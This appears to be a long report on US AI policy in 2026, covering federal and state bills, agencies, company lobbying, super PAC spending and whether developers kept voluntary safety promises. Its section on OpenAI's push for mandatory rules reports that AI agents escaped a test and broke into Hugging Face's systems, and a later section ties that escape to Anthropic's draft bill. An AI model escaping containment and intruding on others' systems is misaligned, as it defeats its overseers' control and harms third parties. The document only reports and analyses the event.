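The administration believes that somebody will build very powerful AI whether or not Americans do. If American companies slow down and Chinese ones don't, it argues, the United States could lose a military and economic advantage that it might never get back, and American safety rules would not bind whoever took the lead. Cyber defenders also need the best models quickly. Trump's June order set up a clearinghouse where companies and agencies find and patch software flaws together, and it will be more effective if their tools are better than the attackers'.

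The administration also has practical objections to regulation. In Executive Order 14365, Trump argued that fifty sets of state rules would hurt start-ups most, because they have few lawyers, and that some states were in effect regulating companies beyond their borders. He also says the government already has "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over the companies, and in June he told prosecutors to prioritize cases of hacking with AI.

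The point about start-ups is strong against broad laws that cover every business using AI, but weaker against a law like California's Senate Bill 53, aimed at large frontier developers. Criminal law can deter a fraudster, but probably not someone who wants to start an epidemic and expects to die in it. It also does little to stop a developer from losing control of a model by accident.

The argument about China depends on how big the American lead is, how long a safety measure takes, and whether China would slow down too. A review of up to 30 days would use up little of a one-year lead, but as much as half of a two-month lead. iDNES.cz reports that Trump and Xi Jinping have discussed AI and agreed that safety measures are necessary, so the White House doesn't seem to regard all cooperation as hopeless.

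Another reason Sacks gave for leaving the decision to the companies was that they face "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enable a damaging cyberattack. Fear of lawsuits is a real incentive, although a company can't pay for harm greater than its worth. But *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Crossan, Franco and Serafino, 2026) reports that the March proposals Sacks helped prepare warned Congress against open-ended liability. Following that advice could weaken the incentive he later relied on, depending on what Congress counted as open-ended.

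### Congress and the states

Congress had passed no comprehensive AI safety law by the elections of November 2026. The leading bill was the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in June. It would require frontier developers to report incidents, continually assess their models' safety and submit to independent audits. It would also let the commerce secretary suspend a model, even one its developer used only internally, if it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). In its original form, the bill would also have stopped states from imposing their own requirements for audits, incident reports and transparency about risks.

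Democrats won both chambers in the elections, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Trahan is now rewriting the FRONTIER Act to include floor preemption, which would let stricter state laws stand, and audits for developers whose AI systems help to build new models. She may go ahead without Obernolte. Other proposals go further. Ted Lieu plans to push a bill requiring developers to be able to shut their systems down, and Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar would pause advanced AI development until a federal safety agency exists. But Trump can veto any of these bills, and Democrats are about 30 votes short of overriding him in the House and 11 short in the Senate.

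It isn't clear how much of this voters asked for. In one exit poll, 56% said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, and voters passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres. But the poll result doesn't distinguish voters angry about electricity bills from those afraid of engineered viruses.

Congress is trying to restrict chip exports to China more tightly than the White House has. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, the administration agreed to let the company sell its powerful H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had cleared Chinese buyers for nearly 880,000 chips from Nvidia and its competitor AMD, though none had shipped. Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China. Johnson and the Democratic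 leader, Hakeem Jeffries, both support adding chip restrictions to this year's defence bill.

The approvals are hard to reconcile with the claim that the US lead over China is too valuable to reduce for the sake of safety. They also show that AI companies have different interests. Nvidia loses sales when Washington restricts exports, while American frontier developers benefit if their Chinese rivals have fewer chips.

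States have asked more of AI developers than the federal government has. Several require safety plans and reports of serious incidents, Illinois requires safety audits, and California passed laws in October 2026 to vet auditors. More state laws may follow, since Democrats now hold 30 governorships, six more than before, and have taken full control of six more state governments.

### What the agencies ask for

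The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests frontier models, but it depends on developers' cooperation. The White House gave it many jobs in the Action Plan, from writing testing guidelines to checking Chinese models for propaganda. CAISI has a budget of $15 million and would need $84 million a year to do them all, according to an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, cited by Axios. Trump's June order lets the NSA decide which models are dangerous and requires only consultation with CAISI's parent agency. This makes some sense for hacking, which the NSA knows well, but it also makes the testing secret, so outside researchers can't check it.

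The Pentagon wants an early look, through the NSA, at models that could be used to attack American networks. It also wants to use the best models itself, which has brought it into conflict with Anthropic over the company's limits on military use, and it has tried to label Anthropic's models a security risk. Removing a developer's own limits may serve the armed forces, but it is not safety-oriented policy.

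The FTC enforces the federal ban on deceptive business practices, and Trump's appointees are trying to use that ban against state AI laws. On 1 July 2026 the commission voted 2–0 to seek comments on a statement that the ban can override laws like Colorado's original AI Act. The theory is that a company deceives its customers if it alters a model's truthful answers, so a state can't require it to. The law firm Crowell & Moring also counts the FTC among the regulators that are investigating alleged harms from AI more and more aggressively. The FTC may therefore protect a developer from a state law while demanding the developer's records for its own investigation.

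The Justice Department has a similar double role. In November it announced a task force against the misuse of AI by foreign states, criminals and fraudsters, according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). The task force also takes over the work of an earlier one that Trump created to sue US states, and will advise on rules that promote AI "without burdensome regulation".

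### When both sides want speed

A government and an AI company can agree at the public's expense if officials have their own reasons to want a model released quickly. People often treat agreement between the two as a good sign because a government is supposed to represent everyone the company might hurt. But the developer has little financial reason to mention harm it would never have to pay for, and an official who mainly fears China has a reason not to ask about that harm.

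The order that Trump declined to sign in May 2026 may be an example. The technology leaders who reportedly called him didn't want a stricter review, and he didn't want to slow them down, so dropping the broader version didn't require corruption. How much safety the public lost depends on what that version would have required and whether officials could have enforced it.

Federal preemption of state AI laws would save companies money, because they would no longer have to meet the strictest state's rules, and it would give the White House the single light standard it wants. If Congress overrides the states without imposing equally strong federal duties, people in California and Illinois will lose protection they have now. The March proposals would have had roughly this result, because the White House asked Congress to override burdensome state laws but require very little of frontier developers.

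Most of the government's aims can help or hurt safety, depending on how officials pursue them.

| Aim | Who pushes it hardest | Effect on developers' revenue | Effect on safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staying ahead of China | White House, Speaker Johnson | Helps, through fast releases and few rules; chip controls also hold back Chinese rivals | Hurts when it means less testing; helps when it means guarding models against theft |
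| Economic growth and investment | White House | Helps | Usually hurts, because it makes any delay look expensive |
| One light national standard | White House, Justice Department, FTC | Helps, by removing the strictest state rules | Hurts unless the federal duties are as strong as the states' |
| Military use | Pentagon | Helps through contracts; hurts a company that refuses some uses | Mixed: pays for research on controlling AI, but puts pressure on companies' own limits |
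| Protection against cyberattack | NSA, Treasury, Homeland Security | Costs up to 30 days before release, but brings in customers who need defending | Helps |
| Protection against biological attack | Parts of the White House and Congress | Costs some testing and delay | Helps, but the June review doesn't cover it |
| Answering public worry | Democrats in Congress, the states | Mostly hurts, through audits, liability and limits on data centres | Helps when it leads to audits and incident reports; limits on data centres do less |

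## Which safety rules do AI companies support, and which do they fight?

AI companies resist some safety rules more than others. A company may welcome a duty to publish its safety plans but fight hard against giving an official the power to block a release. California's SB 1047 is a good first example because the 2024 bill included almost every tool of safety policy.

State senator Scott Wiener wrote California's SB 1047 for AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. A developer would have needed a safety plan, a yearly outside audit and the ability to shut its model down completely. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties, and the attorney general could have sued developers that broke the rules.

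OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that the federal government should set safety rules and that the bill would drive engineers out of California. Elon Musk, who controls xAI, supported it. Anthropic asked for amendments, including one that would have let the state act only after a disaster. Wiener accepted many of them, and Dario Amodei then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. Newsom vetoed the bill.

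Anthropic's amendment would have kept the penalty for a catastrophe, which costs a company nothing in most years, but removed the threat of a lawsuit before any harm occurred. That threat could delay an ordinary release.

### Disclosure

Wiener returned in 2025 with SB 53, which relies mainly on disclosure. Large developers must publish their safety policies and risk analyses, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. Anthropic endorsed the bill, saying it would prefer a federal rule but that AI would not wait for Washington, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat developers with federal or European safety commitments as complying with California's rules. Lawmakers dropped an audit requirement before the final vote, and Newsom signed the bill.

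Anthropic gave up little by supporting SB 53, because it had published a safety framework since 2023. The law's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic took in about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

New York's RAISE Act became more acceptable to companies as it became weaker. The legislature's version would have barred companies from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat offences. In December 2025 Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign a version much closer to SB 53, with fines of up to $3 million. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed this version.

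While Hochul was deciding, a political fund called Leading the Future attacked Alex Bores, a co-author of the bill who was running for Congress. The fund's backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry's AI fight* reports that one of the fund's branches spent $118,350 against Bores shortly before news emerged that Hochul was considering a weaker bill. The timing is suggestive, but Hochul was also hearing from the industry directly, so the attacks may have made no difference.

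Companies are more likely to oppose disclosure that could help competitors or people suing them. xAI sued California over AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. The House bill to regulate AI that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan drafted in June 2026 would have overridden that law, according to Trahan's office, as cited in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

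Companies are not always to blame when a disclosure bill fails. Utah's HB 286, which resembled SB 53, cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

### Audits and liability

Representative Sam Liccardo, whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, told a conference in September 2026 that large developers and safety advocates both support disclosure and outside audits, Saxena reports. Illinois already requires audits under SB 315. The June House draft would have required large developers to hire licensed auditors every six months and give the auditors access to their records, staff and systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Fines could have reached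 $1 million per violation per day.

A company can support audits in principle without agreeing to who chooses the auditor or what happens after a bad result. A developer has less to fear from an auditor it can choose and dismiss. The original version of California's AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with the state and follow rules of conduct. Such rules would protect honest auditors from losing business to more lenient competitors.

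In its original 2025 form, California's SB 813 combined audits with some protection from lawsuits, which companies badly want. Private bodies approved by the state would have certified developers, and a certified developer could have used its certificate as a defence when sued for harm. The fictional developer described earlier is worth $1 trillion and has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that would bankrupt it in court, so its expected liability is $1 billion a year. If a $50 million audit halved its chance of having to pay, the audit would cut its expected liability by $500 million a year, even if its model became no safer. A company could therefore support this kind of audit only because it reduces liability.

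Few AI companies support liability rules. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, which would have exposed developers to large penalties, and SB 53 created no new right for victims to sue. But Anthropic says the federal bill it drafted in 2026 would preserve state common law on liability, which lets courts award damages for carelessness. If Anthropic wanted only protection from lawsuits, it would have tried to override that law.

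### Preemption

Preemption is the one tool on the list that companies request. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* names Meta, OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz among the opponents of state-level regulation, who argue that a patchwork of laws makes compliance difficult. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law.

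CCIA also estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. But about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out. The estimate is also a poor guide to what fifty sets of rules would cost a frontier developer, which can afford the lawyers it needs.

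Anthropic broke with the other AI companies in 2025 by opposing a Republican attempt to ban state AI laws for ten years. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, called the ban "far too blunt an instrument" and asked for a federal transparency standard, according to Quartz's *Anthropic's CEO has a problem with the GOP's push*. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

Under the FRONTIER Act, developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations would accept federal duties in return for relief from new state duties on the same subjects. Obernolte and Trahan published the act's safety provisions in their June draft, then introduced it as a separate bill, H.R. 9925, on 23 July 2026. According to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026), two trade groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the June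 draft, while the labour federation AFL-CIO and the consumer group Public Citizen were among the critics of its preemption clause.

On 19 November Trahan outlined her switch to floor preemption. A company would then have to follow the federal rules without getting relief from state rules, including the strictest state's.

### OpenAI asks for mandatory rules

In March 2025 OpenAI proposed that the government relieve developers of some regulation in exchange for their cooperation, according to Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026). In September 2026 OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules.

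In those eighteen months, states had passed their own safety laws. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents had also escaped from a test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The attack may have persuaded OpenAI's leaders that voluntary promises were too weak. They may equally have concluded that rules were coming anyway and that one national set would be easier to comply with than several state ones.

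OpenAI lobbied between July and September on cybersecurity tests for advanced models, safety oversight systems and antitrust protection for competitors that share information, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). The antitrust protection has a plausible safety purpose, because rivals that want to slow down together have to be able to talk to each other, but it could also help rivals divide up a market.

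OpenAI's call for mandatory rules is weak evidence that it would act against its interests, because a national rule would also bind its competitors and might replace stricter state laws. Support for a specific, expensive requirement that OpenAI was not already meeting would be much better evidence.

### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic went further than OpenAI and wrote a bill. Politico reported on 16 October 2026 that the company had been showing a draft to members of Congress. The draft would require developers to test their most powerful models, publish the findings, maintain a security programme and submit to independent evaluation, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*.

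The dispute was mostly about the government's power to block a model. The government could use this power only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* explains that the danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Mother Jones objects that these conditions leave out harms such as fraud committed with AI.

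| | FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a dangerous model | The commerce secretary | A federal judge in Washington, if the Commerce Department asks |
| Officials' power to write detailed rules | Very strong | Almost none |
| Outside examiners | Independent verification organisations | Evaluators registered with Commerce, whom the developer may pay |
| State rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports | Blocks new obligations | Overrides them |

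Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier developers had offered. He thought it was weaker than the FRONTIER Act, mainly because of the two powers in the table's first rows, but said it had better provisions on auditors' access to information and made clear that auditors would work continuously. Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor, called the draft "astonishingly bad". *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, a post on the blog thezvi, quotes both men and accuses Anthropic of putting its business and political interests ahead of safety.

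Wiener said that the draft would not protect the public well enough. But David Sacks, the former White House adviser, complained that its definition of a frontier model could cover much of Silicon Valley and hurt start-ups, according to *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов* (2026).

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied two days after the leak that the thresholds came directly from California law. The numbers do come from that law, SB 53, and the June House draft used them too. But SB 53 uses them to define the disasters a company must plan for, whereas Anthropic's draft used them to define when the government may intervene. A developer should plan for 50 deaths long before they are imminent, so a number that works for planning can be much too high for intervention.

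Thezvi argues that the Hugging Face attack shows the problem with the draft's threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, since the attack came nowhere near either. The draft measures risk rather than past harm, so an escape that did little damage could still qualify if worse seemed about to happen. But the Commerce Department would have to prove that risk to a judge, perhaps with little evidence beyond a report from an evaluator paid by the developer. Cimino points out that the draft would at least require companies to report such escapes and would let a court halt a model that a developer was using only internally.

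He also promised that Anthropic would reconsider the thresholds, leave states a clearer role in setting standards for evaluators, and look for ways to prevent "evaluator shopping", where a developer picks the most lenient examiner. He defended a serious burden of proof for blocking, because officials could abuse the power, but agreed that the burden must not be so high that they couldn't use the power in an emergency. He said the company was still working out how a government might slow the whole industry. He made these concessions under criticism, so they are weaker evidence of what Anthropic wants than the text it circulated in private.

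Anthropic had a particular reason to fear officials with broad powers. Export controls forced it to suspend two models from 12 June until 1 July, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. Bullock suggested that even someone who takes safety seriously might limit powers that a hostile president could turn against one company. It is unclear whether the draft bill would have prevented another such suspension, because although it would have barred every other agency from suspending a model, Cimino said it would not replace export controls or other national security powers.

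With the draft, Anthropic also partly retreated from its June position that states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law". The company can say it was offering such a law, but its critics' main complaint was that the draft wasn't strong.

### Nvidia and the chip controls

Nvidia's campaign against export controls is the clearest case of an AI company's revenue conflicting with security policy, though Nvidia is a chipmaker rather than a frontier developer. Controls have cost it an estimated $50 billion in sales to China, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. Its federal lobbying spending rose from $640,000 in 2024 to between $4.9 million and $6 million in 2025, depending on the source. Assuming half of the lost sales would have been profit, $6 million of lobbying breaks even if it raises the chance of recovering them by about 1 in 4,000.

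In 2025 the Senate put the GAIN AI Act into its defence bill despite Sacks's objections, according to Mondaq's *AI Accountability And Governance In Focus*. The act would have required chipmakers to serve American customers before foreign ones. Amazon and Microsoft, which buy large numbers of Nvidia's chips, supported it, but Congress left it out of the final law. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied for months for the H200 chip sales to China that the administration allowed that December. The Commerce Department later cleared 150,000 of the chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to Lau and colleagues. Both companies are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies.

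Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that export controls on chips push Chinese customers towards Chinese chipmakers, and that America gains if the world builds its AI on American hardware. If he is right, the controls harm security as well as Nvidia. But Nvidia would have the same financial reason to make this argument if it were false. Anthropic, which gains when its Chinese rivals have fewer chips, has called for tighter controls since early 2025.

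In November 2026 a scandal weakened Nvidia's position. Huang resigned over his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer accused of helping restricted chips reach China. American intelligence officials had reportedly concluded that she was a Chinese intelligence asset. Nvidia's board reinstated him eleven days later, after President Trump lobbied the directors. As Congress prepared hearings and stricter chip rules, Nvidia announced that some overseas cloud companies would have to verify where its chips were. It had a strong reason to offer this small restriction, because Congress was considering a permanent ban on selling its most advanced chips to China.

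### What the companies spend on lobbying

Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia each spent a record amount on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, put their combined spending at about $7.5 million, 61% more than a year earlier. The companies' filings add up to $5.79 million, with Nvidia reporting $2.15 million, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million. Infobae attributes the gap to different accounting methods, since Nvidia reports under a definition in the tax code and the other two under the lobbying law.

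Older technology companies spend more on lobbying. Meta spent $5.9 million in the same quarter, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). Fortune (2026) found that six companies, including Meta, Microsoft and Google's parent, employed 307 lobbyists in the first quarter, more than one for every two members of Congress. Across the whole economy, lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*.

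These sums are tiny for the companies that pay them. Anthropic spent about one dollar on lobbying for every $8,000 of revenue in the third quarter, so a rise in its spending is poor evidence that it feels seriously threatened. The filings also don't show which side a company took. Anthropic listed the AI OVERWATCH Act (a chip-control bill) and a proposal to make data centres pay more of their own electricity costs. As Exame notes, listing a bill doesn't show whether the company supported every part of it or whether the lobbying worked.

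Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, believes the lobbying has worked. In Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026), she says that companies failed to get Congress to block state laws but otherwise had a good quarter, and she attributes the lack of enforceable federal rules to their efforts. Her explanation is plausible, but the White House had its own reasons to favor light regulation, and some of the lobbyists may have been asking for what it already wanted.

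Industry phone calls may have weakened the federal safety order that Trump postponed in May 2026. The claim that they stopped it is also too strong, because he signed a narrower version twelve days later.

### The 2026 elections

Leading the Future and its rival, Public First, are networks of super PACs, funds that can spend unlimited sums on elections but can't give money directly to candidates. Leading the Future wants light federal regulation that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and Brockman and his wife are also among its largest donors, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Public First wants stricter rules. Amodei gave it $1 million, and Anthropic gave millions to a related nonprofit on condition that none of the money went to elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*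 (Sledge, 2026).

Public First says it spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 congressional candidates won. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won, with two more races undecided in NDTV Profit's count. An independent tracker found only $79 million of AI super PAC spending on House and Senate races, so the networks' own totals probably include other kinds of spending.

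The win rates are almost useless as a measure of influence, because most of Leading the Future's general-election spending went to safe seats. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) describes the same tactic by Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's fund, which won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future's largest expenditure on a competitive general-election race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost.

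The most expensive contest was the Democratic primary in Manhattan in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future defeated a candidate it opposed without electing an opponent of regulation, and it lost support as a result. Brockman dropped plans to give another $25 million after OpenAI employees objected, and the investor Ron Conway said he would not donate again. Meta also took back $25 million of the $65 million it had put into the midterms, according to thezvi.

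Helping a candidate win doesn't guarantee his support either. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who became governor-elect of Florida and then supported state AI rules that the fund's donors oppose. But money may still deter politicians who are never targeted, and nobody can count the bills they decide not to write. Companies also need fewer allies to block a federal law than to pass one, because 41 senators can usually stop a bill.

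### What experts on AI policy say about capture

Wei, Ezell and colleagues looked for influence that filings and votes don't show in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024). They held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes with policy experts in January and February 2024. The experts came from government, universities and civil society, and none worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. Two of the researchers independently sorted the anonymised transcripts by theme.

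Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. When they worried about capture, they mostly feared it would lead to weak rules or none. The classic theory of capture instead predicts that large companies will seek strict rules to keep small competitors out. Only three interviewees discussed using rules to affect competition, and one said that barriers to entry hardly matter when training a model costs a billion dollars.

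In 15 interviews, experts identified agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems and solutions officials discuss, as an important way for companies to shape policy. Direct advocacy came up in 13 interviews, influence through academic research in 10, and control of information in 9. A company can set the agenda by publishing its own safety policy first, so that officials start from it when they write a law. SB 53 resembles this, since it mainly requires developers to publish and follow a kind of document that leading developers had already invented. The law turned a promise into a legal duty, so this origin doesn't make it a bad law, but it may explain why companies found it easy to accept.

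The interviews can't be used to measure how much each channel changes policy. The researchers showed interviewees a list of channels before asking which mattered, and they chose interviewees partly through personal referrals. The interviews also took place before any of the current state laws on frontier models existed. The researchers report that many companies are less supportive of regulation in private than in public. This is important if true, but they base it on a few press accounts, not a systematic comparison.

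### Conviction or advantage over rivals

The experts in the study disagreed about why companies sometimes support regulation. One believed that some companies sincerely want to protect public health and safety. A former congressional staffer suggested that large companies want the law to require what they already do, so that competitors have to pay for it too.

SB 53's low cost to Anthropic explains the company's endorsement better than any harm the bill did to others. A company seeking an advantage would support rules that it already meets and its rivals don't. Anthropic's endorsement fits this pattern only loosely, because its main rivals had also published safety frameworks, so the law did little to raise their costs. A wish to hurt start-ups is an even weaker explanation, since the bill's heaviest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

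A company acting from conviction should sometimes support a rule that costs it more than it costs its rivals. None of the positions described here is clearly an example. The closest is probably Anthropic's support for the network around Public First, which helped elect Wiener to Congress even though he wants stricter rules than those in Anthropic's own draft. Any company benefits from allies in Congress, but one that wanted only light regulation would have chosen different allies.

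Conviction may also help explain why Anthropic and Meta, which would face many of the same duties, have funded opposite sides. But their interests differ too, since Anthropic sells to businesses that value caution and Meta makes most of its money from advertising. Musk's record is harder to explain by either conviction or interest. He backed SB 1047, which would have bound his company xAI, but xAI later sued over Colorado's AI law.

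A rule's cost and the control it gives outsiders predict whether a company will support it better than the company's convictions or competitive advantage do. Large developers accept a duty to publish a safety plan and, increasingly, an audit by someone they pay. They resist giving officials the power to stop a release or courts the power to award large damages. Even Anthropic, which accepts in principle that the government should be able to block a model, wanted the government to have to go before a judge and meet a high threshold first.

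Trahan's rewrite of the FRONTIER Act will test this further. It keeps the disclosure and audits that Liccardo says large developers support, but removes the original bill's protection from stricter state laws. Developers' trade groups have sought that protection for years, so a developer that endorses the rewrite will have given up something it wanted.

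## Have AI companies kept their voluntary safety promises?

Most AI bills never become law, so a company can endorse one without having to obey it. A company's own safety promises are a better test than its endorsements, and some are more than three years old. AI companies have mostly kept the promises that required little of them, but on the more demanding ones they have tended to show little evidence of compliance or to change the promise.

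### The White House promises of 2023

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight promises to President Biden's White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024. They promised to:

- have people inside and outside the company attack their models to look for dangers, a practice known as red-teaming
- share information about risks with other companies and with governments
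- protect the weights of unreleased models from thieves
- reward outsiders who report flaws
- help people recognise audio and images that AI has made
- publish what their models can and can't do, and how they tested them
- study AI's risks to society, including bias and threats to privacy
- use AI on problems such as climate change and cancer, and help the public to understand it

The promises were to last until regulations covered the same issues.

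In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to find out whether the companies had kept their promises. The commitments were often too vague to check directly, so the researchers took 30 phrases from them and wrote a yes-or-no criterion for each. For example, the companies had promised to empower their trust and safety teams, which deal with abuse of a product. To meet that criterion, a company had to identify such a team and show that it had adequate resources or the authority to act. The researchers used only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two of them separately scored all 480 combinations of company and criterion. They agreed on 363, and all four researchers settled the rest by discussion.

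The average score was 52%. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft tied for first with 83%, or 25 out of 30 points. Google got 80%, Meta and Amazon 67%, and most of the others between 37% and 53%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The two scorers initially disagreed on about seven points per company, which could account for Google's one-point gap behind the leaders but not for the much wider gap between the leaders and the bottom half.

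Companies scored highest on promises they could keep without giving anything up. All 16 got the point for reporting what their models can do, which is also how they advertise them. All 16 got the point for joining a forum on risks, because they all belonged to a consortium that the government had set up. But only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government, by agreeing to let federal testers examine their models. The average score for labelling AI-made audio and images was 92%, partly because companies that made no such models got full marks, worth up to four points, or 13% of the total.

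The lowest average score, 17%, was for protecting model weights. Eleven companies scored zero, and none got full marks. Some of the eleven hardly develop models, and Meta was giving away the weights of its main models at the time, so they had less to protect. Companies also have a good reason to keep security details private, since publishing them could help thieves. But each of the three criteria had been publicly met by at least one company. Anthropic, for instance, had disclosed that it has a programme to detect insider threats, which probably did not help thieves. Other companies could probably have made similar disclosures.

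The study measures what companies disclosed, which is only loosely related to how safely they behaved. Only one of the eight promises was mainly about publishing, so a company could have kept the other seven in private and still scored badly. Scores could also be too high. Meta got a point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection charities, even though encryption on its platform prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

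The study also doesn't show what companies would have done without the promises. OpenAI started paying outsiders to report security flaws in April 2023, three months before it made its promises to the White House. The researchers' automated search covered actions since the beginning of 2023, so it could include measures that companies took before signing. The first seven signatories scored well above the eight that followed, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's businesses already fitted the promises better, which would be a selection effect. To measure the promises' influence, someone would have had to record each company's practices in June 2023 and again a year or two later. The White House didn't ask for such a record or any progress reports.

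### The frameworks promised at Seoul

The promises companies made at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 were easier to check. Sixteen companies signed at first, including xAI, Samsung and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, and a few joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to explain what level of risk the company would consider intolerable. If the company couldn't keep a model's risks below that level, it promised not to develop or release the model.

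*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists twelve companies that had published a safety framework: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It lists six that had promised one but not published it: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM and Samsung, which also promised one, are in neither group.

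All the leading American developers have published a framework, although xAI missed the deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs before the Seoul summit began, so they didn't have to do anything new. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in the last weeks before the Paris summit. That timing is better evidence that the promise made a difference, because a company that had planned to write a framework anyway could have published it in any month.

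Stelling and her colleagues at SaferAI, a French non-profit, also scored the twelve frameworks. They used 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Four equally weighted groups of criteria covered identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governing the company's decisions about them. A framework got 0% on a criterion it did not address and 100% for exemplary treatment. Firm language scored higher than phrases such as "may consider".

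The median score was 18%. Anthropic came first with 34%, OpenAI got 33%, and Cohere came last with 8%. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it copied whichever framework scored highest on each criterion.

The 18% is more informative when compared with the 54%. The researchers deliberately chose a standard that no AI company meets, but a company can't easily call a measure impractical when a competitor has already committed to it. The gap was widest for governance, where the median was 20% and the best attainable score was 75%. Few companies described a senior executive responsible for risk, and seven of the twelve scored zero for internal audit. Appointing a risk officer or an auditor requires no scientific breakthrough, but it puts someone inside the company who may object to a release, which could be why so few frameworks provide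 for one.

These scores depend heavily on what the scorer looks for. SaferAI gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5% because it also counted things like safety research. There is also reason for caution about the third-place rank of G42, an Emirati company, because SaferAI helped write its framework. However, SaferAI disclosed its role and published its reasoning for every score.

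SaferAI assessed only the text of each framework, not whether the company follows it or how careful the company is in practice. A vague framework is also easier to keep. If a company says only that it may consider a pause, it can train any model without breaking its word.

### Late and missing safety reports

Developers usually publish a report, called a model card or system card, with each major model. It describes the tests they ran and the dangers they found. Anyone can check whether the report came out on the same day as the model. In 2025, three leading developers released models without a report.

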